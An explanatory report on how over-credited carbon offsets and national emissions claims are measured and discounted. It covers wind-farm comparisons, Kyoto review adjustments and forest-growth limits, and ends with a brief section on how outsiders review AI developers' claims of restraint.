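Years after a regulator has issued credits, researchers can estimate the counterfactual by comparing the projects with similar wind farms, forests or households outside the scheme. If they find that only 30% of the credits represent real reductions, a crediting rate of 30%, applied on top of the existing rules, would have made total credits equal real reductions, provided the same projects had still gone ahead.

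### Indian wind farms and their neighbours

In 2011 a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM credits opened at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 7.5-megawatt wind farm without credits opened the same year ten miles away, at Surajbari. The smaller farm had a less windy site and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi very probably was too.

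Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, made this kind of comparison for 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them in the CDM. They counted a CDM wind farm as non-additional only if they found a smaller farm, on a less windy site farther from the grid, that was built without credits in the same state and year. 257 CDM farms met this test, and they accounted for 52% of the credits, or about 27 million.

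The 52% is a minimum, because a wind farm can be non-additional without beating a neighbour on all three measures. The implied crediting rate is therefore at most 48%. If Ruan and colleagues based the 50% assumed in their simulation on this study, they treated the most favourable reading of the evidence as the central estimate.

Calel and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 52%, but they report how the result changes under other assumptions. If they measure distance to power stations instead of substations, the non-additional share rises to about 58% of credits. If they require the neighbour to be a sixth smaller and less windy and a fifth farther from the grid, to allow for hidden costs, it falls to about 31%. If they compare only wind farms of almost the same size, it falls to about 5%. The comparison relied mostly on differences in size, and few wind farms can be proved non-additional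 without them, so the other 95% of credits were not necessarily additional.

One check supports the method. About 200 approved projects had no matching wind farm, possibly because nobody built them. If credits couldn't make those projects profitable, they shouldn't look better than wind farms built without credits, and only 6.8% of the projects did.

The CDM's additionality test also did worse than chance. Calel and colleagues simulated a lottery that randomly handed out the same number of registrations each year, and in 996 of 1,000 draws the clearly non-additional wind farms received fewer credits than they actually did. One likely reason is that India's national authority approved projects for their contribution to development, which favoured large wind farms on good sites. The CDM's Executive Board then had to decide on nearly 15 applications a day in its busiest year, and overall it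 approved more than 95%.

### What share of credits other projects achieved

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, accepting only experiments and studies with a credible comparison. The results cover 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Probst and colleagues estimate that 812 million of these credits were not real reductions, which leaves about 16% that were.

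They calculate the achieved share as

achieved share = *A* × (*B* − *P* − *L*) / *C*

where *A* is the additional share, *B* the baseline emissions, *P* the project's own emissions, *L* the emissions it pushes elsewhere (called leakage) and *C* the number of credits. Suppose the factory from the opening example received 1,000 credits and emitted 3,000 tonnes. If an evaluator puts the baseline at 3,700 tonnes, leakage at 100 tonnes and the additional share at 0.5, the achieved share is 0.5 × 600 / 1,000, or 30%.

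Few of the studies measure every term. The main cookstove study recalculated the fuel saved by 51 projects but did not examine additionality or leakage, so the true share could be lower than its 10.9%. The study behind the Chinese wind farm figure examined only additionality. It found no statistically significant evidence that CDM-supported farms were less profitable than others, so Probst and colleagues set the achieved share at zero. Zero is a strong reading of that result, because a study can miss a small effect.

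Two evaluations of forest credits in California seem to disagree completely. The state gives forest owners a large batch of credits at the start if their land holds more carbon per acre than the regional average. In *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets*, Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) replaced that average with one for forests of similar tree species and recalculated the credits of 65 projects. They found that 30 million of the 102 million credits were excess, or 29.4% (90% confidence interval 20.1% to 37.8%), which implies a crediting rate of about 71%.

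Probst and colleagues put the rate for the same programme at zero, based on two studies that compared 106 projects with similar land and found no significant change in how owners managed their forests. This result and that of Badgley and colleagues can both be right, because Badgley and colleagues corrected an error in the average but did not examine whether the owners would otherwise have cut down the trees.

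| Project type | Projects evaluated | Implied crediting rate | Range or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power in India (Calel and colleagues) | 476 | At most 48% | Upper limit varies from 42% to 95% |
| Wind power in China (Probst and colleagues) | 1,494 | 0% | No significant effect found |
| Efficient cookstoves (Probst and colleagues) | 52 | 11% | 0% in a trial of one project |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas (Probst and colleagues) | 2 | 16% | Very small sample |
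| Avoided deforestation (Probst and colleagues) | 48 | 25% | 8% or 42%, depending on the research team |
| Destroying HFC-23 (Probst and colleagues) | A few | 68% | Very small sample |
| Forest management in California, regional average corrected (Badgley and colleagues) | 65 | 71% | 62% to 80% |
| Forest management in the US, compared with similar land (Probst and colleagues) | 106 | 0% | No significant effect found |

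Only the 62% to 80% range is a statistical interval. Probst and colleagues also plot error bars for each type, but they calculate them from the spread among projects using only each study's central estimate, so the bars leave out the uncertainty within the studies.

### Differences within a project type

A single rate for each project type would still be wrong for many projects. Badgley and colleagues estimate that only 499 of every 1,000 credits issued to one forest project in northern California were justified. A uniform discount of 29.4% would leave that project with 706 of every 1,000 credits, and would take 294 of every 1,000 from a project that had earned them all with a correct baseline.

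Ownership seems to matter too. One of the studies that Probst and colleagues used found that harvests fell on land owned by timber investment managers and real estate trusts but rose on other owners' land, so the average effect was zero. A regulator who used that average would refuse credits to both groups.

Over-crediting in cookstove projects depends heavily on the method of measurement. Most developers rely on occasional surveys, and households may tell the surveyor what they think the developer wants to hear. A Gold Standard method that meters the stove or its fuel carries the lowest risk of over-crediting. If a metered project saved 1,000 tonnes, a crediting rate of 11% would give it only 110 credits, leaving its developer little reason to use meters instead of surveys.

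### Whether existing deductions were large enough

The deductions in use were mostly far too small to cover these gaps. Cabiyo and Field (2025) report in *Embracing imperfection* that uncertainty deductions are often 10% or less. Even HFC-23 projects, the best performers in the synthesis by Probst and colleagues, would have needed a further deduction of 32%.

The measured gap is also in addition to any deduction the programme has already made, because evaluators start from the credits it issued. Suppose a forest project claims 1,000 tonnes and the programme deducts 10%, leaving 900 credits. If 24.7% of those are real, they represent about 222 tonnes, so the discount on the original claim should have been 78%.

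HFC-23 also shows how a discount for doubtful additionality can miss the main problem. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues used a discount of only 5% as an example for this project type, but some factories produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. About a third of the credits were false, even though nearly every project may have been additional. The response was more extreme for SF6, with waste gas at up to 85 times the international default values.

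Some rules credit too little. Probst and colleagues note that a newer CDM method for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants probably credits less than the real reduction. Such caution can make up for over-crediting elsewhere, but only if few enough of the credited cuts would have happened anyway. Suppose ten plants each cut 1,000 tonnes and a cautious formula credits each with 800, so the regulator issues 8,000 credits. If two of the plants would have made the cut anyway, those credits match 8,000 additional tonnes. If four would have, only 6,000 tonnes are additional.

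So the regulator still has to know roughly how many projects are non-additional, and be able to act if the number grows. In *Managing Uncertainty in Carbon Offsets*, Haya, Cullenward and colleagues (2020) review how California, which judges types of project instead of individual ones, developed its rules for methane from mines and for rice growing. They conclude that judging by type can reduce over-crediting but not eliminate it, and only if the regulator analyses each set of rules carefully, estimates reductions conservatively and keeps monitoring the results. They would also restrict the programme to project types whose uncertainty is manageable. California lacked several of these elements, and Haya and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain even with best practice.

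Restricting the programme matters most for the balancing argument. A 20% margin of caution can offset a modest number of free riders, but it would do almost nothing for a project type where three quarters of the credits are false. Cabiyo and Field also describe under-crediting as rare, so most programmes have little margin to offset false credits.

### Why last decade's average may be the wrong number

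A measured rate describes projects that developers chose under the rules of the time. The Global Carbon Council, for example, accepts wind power, which Verra and Gold Standard have mostly excluded. The zero measured for Chinese wind farms is a good reason to be suspicious of those projects, though it comes from farms financed between 2007 and 2012. Forest programmes have also replaced some of the baselines that researchers criticised, and nobody can yet measure how well the new ones work over a decade.

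A discount can also change who joins. In the Southern Cascades of California and Oregon, the programme averaged wet, carbon-rich forests with drier ones. Nearly all the region's projects were in the wet western part, where an ordinary forest qualified for credits without any change in management. If the regulator had kept that average and applied a 29.4% discount, owners in the wet part would still have had the most to gain from joining, while owners with little excess carbon might have stayed out. The average error among those who joined could then have risen above 29.4%.

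Evaluators have to choose baselines too. Two research teams, one led by West and one by Guizar-Coutiño, studied many of the same projects to prevent deforestation. West's team estimated an achieved share of 8.2% across all the projects it analysed, while Guizar-Coutiño's team estimated 42% across its own set. Part of the gap arises because the two sets of projects differed. For the 26 projects both teams examined, the estimates were 10.5% and 18.5%, and the correlation between their project-level results was only 0.4. Probst and colleagues suggest that the teams' choice of comparison forests may explain some of the difference.

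Both teams took the developers' figures for carbon per hectare as given. A separate study of 12 projects found those figures 23% to 30% higher than values in the scientific literature. If that holds generally, the 24.7% for avoided deforestation would fall to about 19% or 20%. Probst and colleagues left this correction out because they thought it needed more research.

The evaluations also share some authors. Haya worked on the Californian study by Badgley and colleagues, the main cookstove study and the synthesis that includes it, and West also co-authored the synthesis. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat each paper as independent evidence for a high discount, although the overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and different methods point the same way.

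These measurements are good enough to reject full credit for most of the project types in the table, but they are much weaker grounds for choosing between 15% and 25%. An earlier assessment of the CDM (Cames et al., 2016) helps even less with that choice because it relied on expert judgments of how likely each project type was to be additional.

### Whether the best discount equals the non-additional share

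According to some economic models, even a perfect measurement of over-crediting would not settle the right discount. The break-even rule keeps world emissions unchanged, but economists usually look for the discount that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the harm emissions do.

Klemick's 2012 working paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *What is the Optimal Offsets Discount under a Second-Best Cap & Trade*, models an economy with three sectors. The first has an emission cap, the second can sell credits to the first, and the third is outside the scheme. When the second sector cuts production to earn credits, customers may switch to the third, where higher emissions then cancel part of the reduction.

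If the government can choose the cap as well as the discount, the best discount equals the leakage rate. If protecting one forest saves 1,000 tonnes but loggers move and release 300 tonnes elsewhere, the crediting rate should be 70%. Non-additional credits don't require a further discount, because the government can tighten the cap instead. If the cap is 10,000 tonnes and 400 tonnes of credits are non-additional, lowering the cap to 9,600 tonnes cancels their effect.

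Governments often can't change the cap so easily. When the cap and baseline are fixed, Klemick's result becomes, in simpler notation,

best crediting rate = 1 − *L* − (1 − *p* / *h*) × *Q* / *S*

Here *L* is leakage as a share of the reduction, *p* is the price of a permit to emit one tonne under the cap, and *h* is the harm a tonne does. *Q* is the number of tonnes claimed. *S* is the number of extra tonnes suppliers would cut if the crediting rate rose by 100 percentage points and they kept responding at the current pace.

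Suppose developers claim 1,000 tonnes, of which 600 are additional, leakage is 10%, and *S* is 800 tonnes. Klemick cites an EPA projection of about $20 for the 2020 permit price under the Waxman-Markey bill, and a US government estimate of $25 for the harm. These give a best crediting rate of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.25, or 65%. The break-even rate, after leakage, would be 54%.

The answer changes a great deal with the other inputs, although the additional share stays at 60%:

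- If the permit price equalled the harm, the best rate would be 90%, because the scheme as a whole would already be strict enough.
- If suppliers could cut fewer extra tonnes at a reasonable cost, so that *S* was 400, the rate would be 40%.
- If the harm were $190 a tonne, the US estimate that Calel and colleagues use, the formula would give a negative number, meaning no credits at all.

Non-additional credits do affect the result indirectly, because a baseline that is too high raises *Q* and the extra credits lower the permit price. But a loose cap has a similar effect. Klemick points out that a discount could be worthwhile even if every credit were real, because the cap was too loose.

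These results are hard to turn into a policy. Estimates of leakage in forestry and agriculture range from zero to more than 90%. The model also leaves out measurement error and the risk that stored carbon escapes, and it treats whole sectors as single participants, which avoids the problem of the wrong projects signing up. Someone who has promised that credits will not raise emissions can't use the 65%, because in the example it would raise them.

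Kaushal and Rosendahl's *Optimal Discounting of Forest Offsets in the Carbon Market* considers leakage from the buyers of credits, such as European steel or cement makers that might move abroad if they had to pay the full carbon price. The model lets such industries hand in forest credits instead of permits, but may require more than one credit for each permit. Kaushal and Rosendahl find that this can benefit the world as a whole, with each credit counting for less than a full tonne. The 2019 version adds that this holds only under certain conditions, and its simulations suggest requiring several forest credits for each EU permit.

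The ratio presumably depends on prices. If a permit costs 80 euros and a forest credit costs 10, a firm that hands in four credits in place of the permit pays 40 euros. It has less reason to leave Europe, and it still pays for four claimed tonnes of forest protection. If credits cost 25 euros, four of them would cost more than the permit, so the firm would buy the permit. Neither calculation uses the share of credits that are additional.

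### Adjusting the credits later

A registry could correct the number of credits as evidence comes in, instead of fixing a discount in advance. Cabiyo and Field, one of whom works for the carbon management company Carbon Direct, want registries to treat over-crediting as they already treat forest fires. When stored carbon escapes, a registry such as Verra cancels credits from a reserve called a buffer pool, to which projects contribute roughly 10% to 20% of their credits. No such reserve covers credits that are later found to be miscalculated.

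Under their proposal, a project would first receive only the credits that the low end of the uncertainty range supports. If it claims 1,000 tonnes and the low end is 300, the registry issues 300 credits and holds back 700. If an improved method later supports 550 tonnes, the registry releases another 250. If the new method supports only 200, the registry cancels 100 credits from the pool to make up the difference. An ordinary uncertainty deduction, by contrast, is usually permanent.

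The chance of a later release rewards better data, but it also makes developers' income harder to predict. A project that needs 500 credits to break even may not find a lender when only 300 are certain, even if it would eventually have received 550.

A pool can cover over-crediting only if its own credits are sound. If 25% of the credits in it are real, the registry must cancel four credits to replace one missing tonne. Verra's existing pool for fires and similar losses holds just over 70 million credits, while Probst and colleagues estimate a shortfall of 812 million across several programmes. Cabiyo and Field accept that reserves and insurance suit uncertainty better than consistent bias, and say the bias must be fixed first. They also warn that registries, which earn fees on each credit, may be slow to adopt a method that cancels many of them.

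Some brokers already use stricter assumptions to recalculate the credits in their portfolios and sell the smaller number. Cabiyo and Field think this works for accounting errors, such as an inflated forest baseline, but not for doubts about whether an individual project was additional. Nobody independently audits the recalculations.

Insurers have mostly avoided covering credit quality. Start-ups in this market tend to cover the risk that a developer fails to deliver the credits at all. The insurer Swiss Re has pointed to the long time spans and high uncertainty involved. In 2024 the World Bank's guarantee agency launched a scheme for carbon markets, but it covers political and regulatory risks, such as a government banning exports of credits. Cabiyo and Field suggest extending such guarantees to treat miscalculated credits as a breach of contract.

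Any such contract would need a rule for deciding whether credits had failed. Two teams evaluated the same 26 forest projects; West's estimates would support 105 of every 1,000 credits, and Guizar-Coutiño's would support 185. The parties could prevent a dispute over the payout by naming one method in advance, but the buyer's protection would then depend on that method's result, even if it was wrong about the forest.

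## How reviewers have corrected or discounted what governments report

Governments agreed in advance on a method for correcting national emissions figures. Under Article 5.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, teams of international experts could replace part of a country's figures with a deliberately cautious estimate of their own. These replacements, called adjustments, relied on a published table of factors.

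An adjustment corrects an estimate of something that happened. A country emitted a definite amount in 2010, even if nobody measured it exactly, and reviewers can estimate that amount more accurately using records of fuel sales, cattle numbers or the area planted with rice. Kyoto reviewers never had to estimate a counterfactual, because national targets compared a country's actual emissions with its actual emissions in a base year, usually 1990.

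Reviewers avoided the counterfactual, which made their work much easier but meant they were not judging effort. Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, reports that industrialised countries' emissions in 2008 to 2012 were 11% to 17% below the 1990 level, largely because of economic changes in the former Soviet Union and central Europe. If a country's emissions fell because its steelworks went bankrupt, reviewers could confirm the fall, and it counted in full towards the target.

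### When reviewers could step in

UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) sets out the rules for the first Kyoto period, 2008 to 2012. Every industrialised country with a target submitted a yearly inventory estimating its emissions from each source. Reviewers could adjust an inventory only where an estimate was missing or the country had not followed the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

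Under Kyoto, a very uncertain figure therefore counted in full as long as the country had used an approved method. Reviewers adjusted figures for uncertainty only when a country had broken the reporting rules, whereas ART takes an uncertainty deduction from every forest claim.

If a government didn't supply the data needed to check an estimate, reviewers had to assume that the government had not followed the guidelines. Otherwise, a government could have protected a bad estimate by not explaining how it was made.

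The UN secretariat chose the reviewers from a list of experts nominated by governments. Nobody could review their own country, or any country that had nominated or funded them. Each team had one lead reviewer from an industrialised country and one from a developing country, and had to avoid political judgments.

Before making an adjustment, the team had to give the country a chance to fix the problem itself:

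| Step | Time allowed | Weeks since the inventory was due |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers list the problems and say which would need an adjustment | 25 weeks | 25 |
| The country responds and can send revised estimates | 6 weeks | 31 |
| Reviewers write a draft report, with adjustments for anything still unresolved | 8 weeks | 39 |
| The country comments and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 4 weeks | 43 |
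| Reviewers finish the report | 4 weeks | 47 |

A country whose language was not an official UN language could get four more weeks, which left one week before the one-year deadline. A country that didn't reply to a proposed adjustment in time was considered to have accepted it.

Letting governments correct their figures before an adjustment weakened the deterrent against low reporting. A government that emitted 1,000 tonnes from some source could report 800 and, if the reviewers objected, submit the correct figure within six weeks to avoid the adjustment. Adjustments therefore only affected governments that could not or would not produce an acceptable figure. This makes sense if the aim is to get good inventories, as the governments said it was, but it does little to punish deliberate underreporting.

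### How reviewers calculated the new figure

Reviewers had to replace as little of a country's estimate as possible. Most inventory estimates multiply an activity, such as hectares of rice, by an emission factor, such as methane per hectare. If only the area was wrong, the reviewers replaced the area and kept the country's emission factor.

When they had to replace the whole estimate, they worked down a list of five methods and used the first that suited the case:

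1. The IPCC's simplest method, with its standard values.
2. An extension of the country's own trend from other years.
3. An extension of that trend based on a related statistic, such as population or economic output.
4. An inference from another gas or source in the same inventory, such as methane from burning fuel when the CO2 is known.
5. The average emission rate in a group of similar countries.

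Reviewers used the country's own data where they could, unless those data had caused the problem. The UNFCCC told them not to generate new data or spend a long time searching for national data. Reviewers had only a few weeks, and governments wanted different teams to treat similar problems in similar ways, even if a longer investigation might have produced a better estimate.

The last step was to multiply the result by a conservativeness factor, which moves an estimate in the direction that avoids flattering the country:

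*M* × *CF* = adjusted estimate

Here *M* is the reviewers' own estimate, or the single component that they replaced, and *CF* is the factor.

If a country reports 900 tonnes of CO2-equivalent from methane in its rice fields and doesn't explain or correct the figure when it can't be supported, reviewers make their own estimate using the IPCC's standard method. Suppose they get 1,000 tonnes. To be cautious, they multiply this by 1.12, the factor for rice methane in a target year, which gives 1,120 tonnes. The country's reported emissions rise by 220 tonnes, 100 from the new estimate and 120 from the factor.

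If the only problem had been the area planted, the factor would have been 1.06, because area is easier to measure than methane per hectare. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a corrected figure of 1,000 tonnes would have become 1,060.

For the base year, a cautious estimate is low rather than high, because higher base-year emissions give a country a larger allowance. The factor for rice methane is then 0.89, which reduces an estimate of 1,000 tonnes to 890. For a country that had promised an 8% cut, this 110-tonne reduction would lower its allowance over the five years by 0.92 × 110 × 5, or 506 tonnes. The country could never recover those tonnes, because a base-year adjustment became permanent once the UN had set the allowance. For target years, a country could still replace the adjustment with a better estimate of its own until it submitted its 2012 inventory.

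An adjustment could never work in the country's favour. If the rice calculation had come out below the 900 tonnes the country reported, the reviewers would have kept the reported figure.

### Where the factors came from

UNFCCC sorted sources into five bands according to how uncertain their estimates were:

| Estimated uncertainty | Uncertainty assigned to the band | Factor for emissions in a target year | Factor for emissions in the base year |
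|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

For CO2 absorbed by forests and soils, the last two columns swap places, because a high figure here makes the country's results look better. If reviewers estimated that a forest had absorbed 1,000 tonnes in a target year and the factor was 0.73, the country could count 730 tonnes, a discount of 27%.

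The factors for target-year emissions are based on the 75th percentile, which leaves a 25% chance that true emissions are above the adjusted figure. Base-year factors use the 25th percentile for the same reason.

The calculation assumes a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that can't go below zero and has a long upper tail. It suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. UNFCCC describes the calculation in words and gives no formula, but the following reconstruction reproduces all ten factors in the table:

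factor = (1 + *U*)^0.344 for target-year emissions

factor = (1 + *U*)^−0.344 for base-year emissions

*U* is the band's assigned uncertainty. For rice methane it is 0.4, and 1.4^0.344 is 1.12. The exponent also fits the description. In a normal distribution, the 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean and the top of the 95% interval is 1.96 above it, and 0.674/1.96 is 0.344. The assigned uncertainty therefore seems to mark the upper end of a 95% interval.

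Sorting sources into uncertainty bands makes the factor jump at the boundaries. An estimate with an uncertainty of 50% gets a factor of 1.12, while one with 51% gets 1.21. The factor also never exceeds 1.37. For an uncertainty of 300%, the reconstructed formula would give 1.61, so using 1.37 raises the risk of understating emissions from 25% to about 33%. The World Bank's deductions for forest credits have the same weakness.

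Experts guessed some of the uncertainty ranges, where the IPCC gave none and nobody could calculate one from its other figures. A wrong guess has a limited effect because the factors change slowly from one uncertainty band to the next. If the experts put a source in the 75% band when it belonged in the 150% band, the adjusted estimate would be about 12% too low.

Reviewers could also depart from the table if they thought the result was not conservative enough, or far too conservative, for a particular country, but they had to explain why in their report. Governments were evidently uneasy about this freedom, since they also asked the lead reviewers to consider limiting it.

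### Why a best estimate was not enough

Dropping the factor and filling each gap with the reviewers' best estimate would have been fairer on average, but it would have rewarded some governments for leaving gaps.

A government may know that its rice fields emit 1,100 tonnes and that the standard method gives 1,000. Without a factor, it would be counted as emitting 100 tonnes too few if it reported nothing. With the factor of 1.12, it would be counted as emitting 1,120 tonnes, 20 too many, so it does better to report. A government that emits 1,200 tonnes would still be counted as emitting 80 tonnes too few if it reported nothing. Because the factor is based on the 75th percentile, roughly one government in four would be in that position.

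The factor would have to be much higher to remove this temptation for nearly everyone. Covering 97.5% of cases in the rice band would take a factor of about 1.4, which would be harsh on countries whose only fault was poor record-keeping. Governments chose a milder factor and added a separate penalty for countries that needed large or repeated adjustments.

### Disputes and lost trading rights

If a country rejected an adjustment, the case went to the enforcement branch of Kyoto's Compliance Committee. The branch's ten members all needed legal experience. Two came from industrialised countries, two from developing countries, one from each of the five UN regional groups and one from the small island states. They had twelve weeks to decide and could ask for expert advice.

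A country could not appeal further against an adjustment on its own. It could appeal to the full meeting of governments only over a ruling on its emission target, and only if it believed it had been denied due process. Three quarters of the governments voting would then have had to agree to override the ruling. Technical experts therefore handled the calculation, people with legal training handled disagreements, and other governments had little opportunity to bargain over the number.

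A country with large adjustments could also lose the right to trade under Kyoto. The version of the rules for 2013 to 2020, in UNFCCC's *Greenhouse gas inventories and additional information submitted by Parties*, has three triggers:

- Adjustments raised the country's total emissions by more than 7% in any one year.
- The yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the period.
- Reviewers adjusted the same major source, accounting for at least 2% of emissions, three years in a row. There was an exception for countries that had asked for help in advance.

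A country that reported 100 million tonnes and had its figure adjusted to 108 million would fail at once. A country whose figures were adjusted by 4.5% every year would fail in the fifth year, when the adjustments added up to 22.5%.

Ordinary faults would rarely trigger either of the first two conditions. If rice made up 2% of a country's reported emissions, raising the rice figure from 900 to 1,120 tonnes would add only about 0.5% to the total. But the fault would meet the third condition if the government left it in place for three years. This seems sensible, since a government that ignores the same complaint three times is probably not making an honest mistake.

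But the penalty brought back a pass-fail test. A country at 6.9% kept its trading rights and one at 7.1% lost them, even though the difference could easily come from a factor that experts had guessed. Losing those rights could matter far more than the adjustment itself to a country that had allowances to sell or needed to buy them.

### How often reviewers used this power

Adjustments seem to have been uncommon, at least at first. UNFCCC's *Status of submission and review of the initial reports* (2008) covers the 37 reviews carried out by May 2008, which settled each country's base year and allowance. Reviewers made adjustments "in a few cases". They and the governments found the calculations time-consuming and sometimes struggled to meet the deadlines.

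All but two of the reports published by then had no unresolved compliance questions, because the countries had dealt with the problems first. Greece was already barred from full participation in Kyoto's trading mechanisms, so governments had some reason to take the reviewers seriously, although UNFCCC does not link the Greek case to an adjustment. Governments may have corrected more figures to avoid an adjustment than reviewers changed by making one. We can't tell how many figures the threat accounts for, because some governments would have corrected their errors if reviewers had simply asked.

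Pulles examined how much work these reviews took and what they achieved. Experts and UN staff spent about 4,000 working days a year reviewing roughly 40 countries. A review that included a visit took about 150 working days, and one done from the UN's offices in Bonn took about 83. These figures are rough because they come from a survey that 46 of about 200 people answered.

Reviews had little effect on the numbers. Pulles compared each country's estimates of its 2008 emissions in successive inventories from 2010 to 2014. Most changes in the main sectors were between 0.03% and 3%, and there were about as many increases as decreases. Almost all were within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, which is generally 3% to 8% for a national total. Pulles concluded that the changes, including any that resulted from adjustments, were technically irrelevant, because nobody could show that the later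 figures were closer to the truth.

Land use was the exception. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported in some inventories that their land had released carbon in 2008, and in others that it had absorbed carbon that year. Reviewers had accepted these figures year after year. Pulles suspected that the IPCC's guidance was either underdeveloped or open to several readings, and suggested leaving land use out of the reports if the science couldn't settle the question.

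This is good evidence that reviewers were not uncovering large errors by 2010, but it doesn't show that the reviews were pointless. Pulles used the figures countries originally submitted, whereas adjustments go into the UN's accounts, so some may never have appeared in these data. Most countries also had working inventory systems from about 2007, so the worst faults may have been gone before the comparison began.

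The data also cannot show what governments would have reported if nobody had been checking. Pulles accepts that reviews may build confidence and deter cheating, but measuring the deterrence would require knowing that counterfactual. Reviewers therefore face a problem in justifying their own work that they could avoid when judging emissions.

Pulles proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that changes a country's total emissions by less than a third or a half of the uncertainty in that total. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, give or take 5 million, the threshold would be about 1.7 to 2.5 million tonnes. This would save a lot of work, but a government that knew the threshold could understate several sources by a million tonnes each. With allowances at 10 euros a tonne, every million tonnes would be worth 10 million euros. The threshold would be safer if it applied to the combined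 effect of all the issues in an inventory.

In 2021, 42 countries submitted inventories, but the UN arranged individual reviews of only 21 because it lacked the funds, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information reported by Parties* (2021). Reviews also continued for several years after the target period ended. In February 2024, a team at UNFCCC's offices was still reviewing the United Kingdom's closing report for 2013 to 2020.

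The final judgment on each target was a yes or a no, however careful the review. A country with an allowance of 500 million tonnes that reported 495 million, accurate to within 5%, would pass, although there would be about a 35% chance that its true emissions were over the limit. Pulles points out that no expert could settle such a case on scientific grounds, but adds that none had arisen in the first Kyoto period.

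### An 85% discount on forest growth

Kyoto negotiators had to deal with a counterfactual when they decided how much forest growth countries could count. Trees absorb more carbon when the air contains more CO2, and nitrogen pollution can fertilise them. Forests planted before 1990 also kept growing whatever governments did afterwards. In the decisions reported by the UNFCCC, governments agreed that countries should not get credit for any of this growth, because it did not come from new effort.

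Nobody can look at a tree and tell how much of its growth is due to better management. For 2008 to 2012, the negotiators therefore used an 85% discount, together with a separate 3% cap, as a guide to how much each country could count from managing its existing forests. Crediting 15% of the growth amounts to assuming that the other 85% would have happened anyway. The decision includes no reason for choosing 85% rather than 70% or 95%.

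The negotiators also used the discount to help set a fixed limit for each country, rather than applying it to each year's growth. Suppose a country's forests were expected to absorb 10 million tonnes a year, and its limit was 15% of that, or 1.5 million. The country could count only 15% of the growth if its forests absorbed 10 million tonnes, but all of it if they absorbed 1 million. Once over the limit, the government gained nothing by managing its forests better, whereas an 85% discount on each year's growth would still have given it 15 tonnes for every extra 100.

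Bargaining changed the limits too. Governments took "national circumstances" into account, including how hard a country would find it to meet its target. Russia's limit rose from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year (about 121 million tonnes of CO2). Japan got 13 million tonnes of carbon, Canada 12 million and Germany 1.24 million. The governments said that none of this should set a precedent for later periods.

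The forest limits and the inventory factors came out of the same negotiations, but the factors look much less political. Governments could agree on a table for rice methane and nitric acid without knowing which of them would need it, whereas each could see exactly what it stood to gain from the forest limits. That is a good reason to settle the rules for a discount before anyone knows whose claims it will reduce.

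### Recounting climate finance and grading pledges

Outside the UN's reviews, campaigners and researchers have tried to judge something closer to effort. Oxfam, the aid charity, recalculates the money that rich countries say they provide to help developing countries deal with climate change. Its two main corrections are to count a loan only at its grant equivalent (roughly what the borrower saves compared with a loan on market terms) and to count only part of a project's budget if climate is one of several aims.

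A government might lend $100 million for a road on terms that save the borrower $30 million. If 40% of the project is for flood protection, a reviewer who counts only that share of the savings would credit the government with $12 million. In their 2025 report on climate finance, Oxfam and the charity CARE valued the $116 billion reported for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion, a discount of 70% to 76%.

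Governments that report the full value of their loans can answer that UN rules allow it, since reporting the grant equivalent is voluntary. They can also say that the borrower does receive $100 million to spend. Both points are fair, but they concern the amount transferred, while Oxfam is asking how much the lender gave up. Neither correction settles the counterfactual question of whether the government would have spent the same money on ordinary aid anyway.

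In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj and colleagues graded 35 national net-zero targets by whether the target was legally binding, whether the government had a credible plan for meeting it, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. About 90% of the targets were rated as lower or much lower confidence. The researchers then made several projections of global warming, some of which counted more of the pledges than others.

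A low grade means a pledge is less likely to come true, but it doesn't give a crediting rate, such as 20% or 60%. Outsiders can check a law, a plan and an emissions trend without knowing what a government privately intends. Because the grades are forecasts, their accuracy can eventually be checked too. If most of the low-graded countries reach net zero on time, the grading was too harsh. Reviewers can't test a discount this way when it applies to a claim about what a government would otherwise have done.

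## Claims of restraint by AI developers and how they are reviewed now

Restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo building or releasing a system it could have built or released. Reviewers of restraint have to judge a training run or release that didn't happen, and usually only the developer knows how close it came to happening. They have no equivalent of the base year that reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could compare a country's emissions with.

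Reviewers rely mostly on public information: release dates, prices, the developer's safety policy and the system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks. Outside testers may have tried the model, and a few have seen internal documents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims.

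### Five kinds of restraint

| Claim | What outsiders can observe | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The release date, and any earlier date the developer announced | The product wasn't finished |
| Limited access | Who can use the model, and how it does in outside tests | Too little computing power to serve everyone, or a legal restriction |
| Cap on training | Measurements the developer publishes | The developer had no plans to exceed the cap |
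| Paused project | The announcement, and when the model eventually appears | Repairs or legal risk after an accident |
| Internal use only | Very little, unless the developer discloses the model | The model is new, or worth more as a research tool than as a product |

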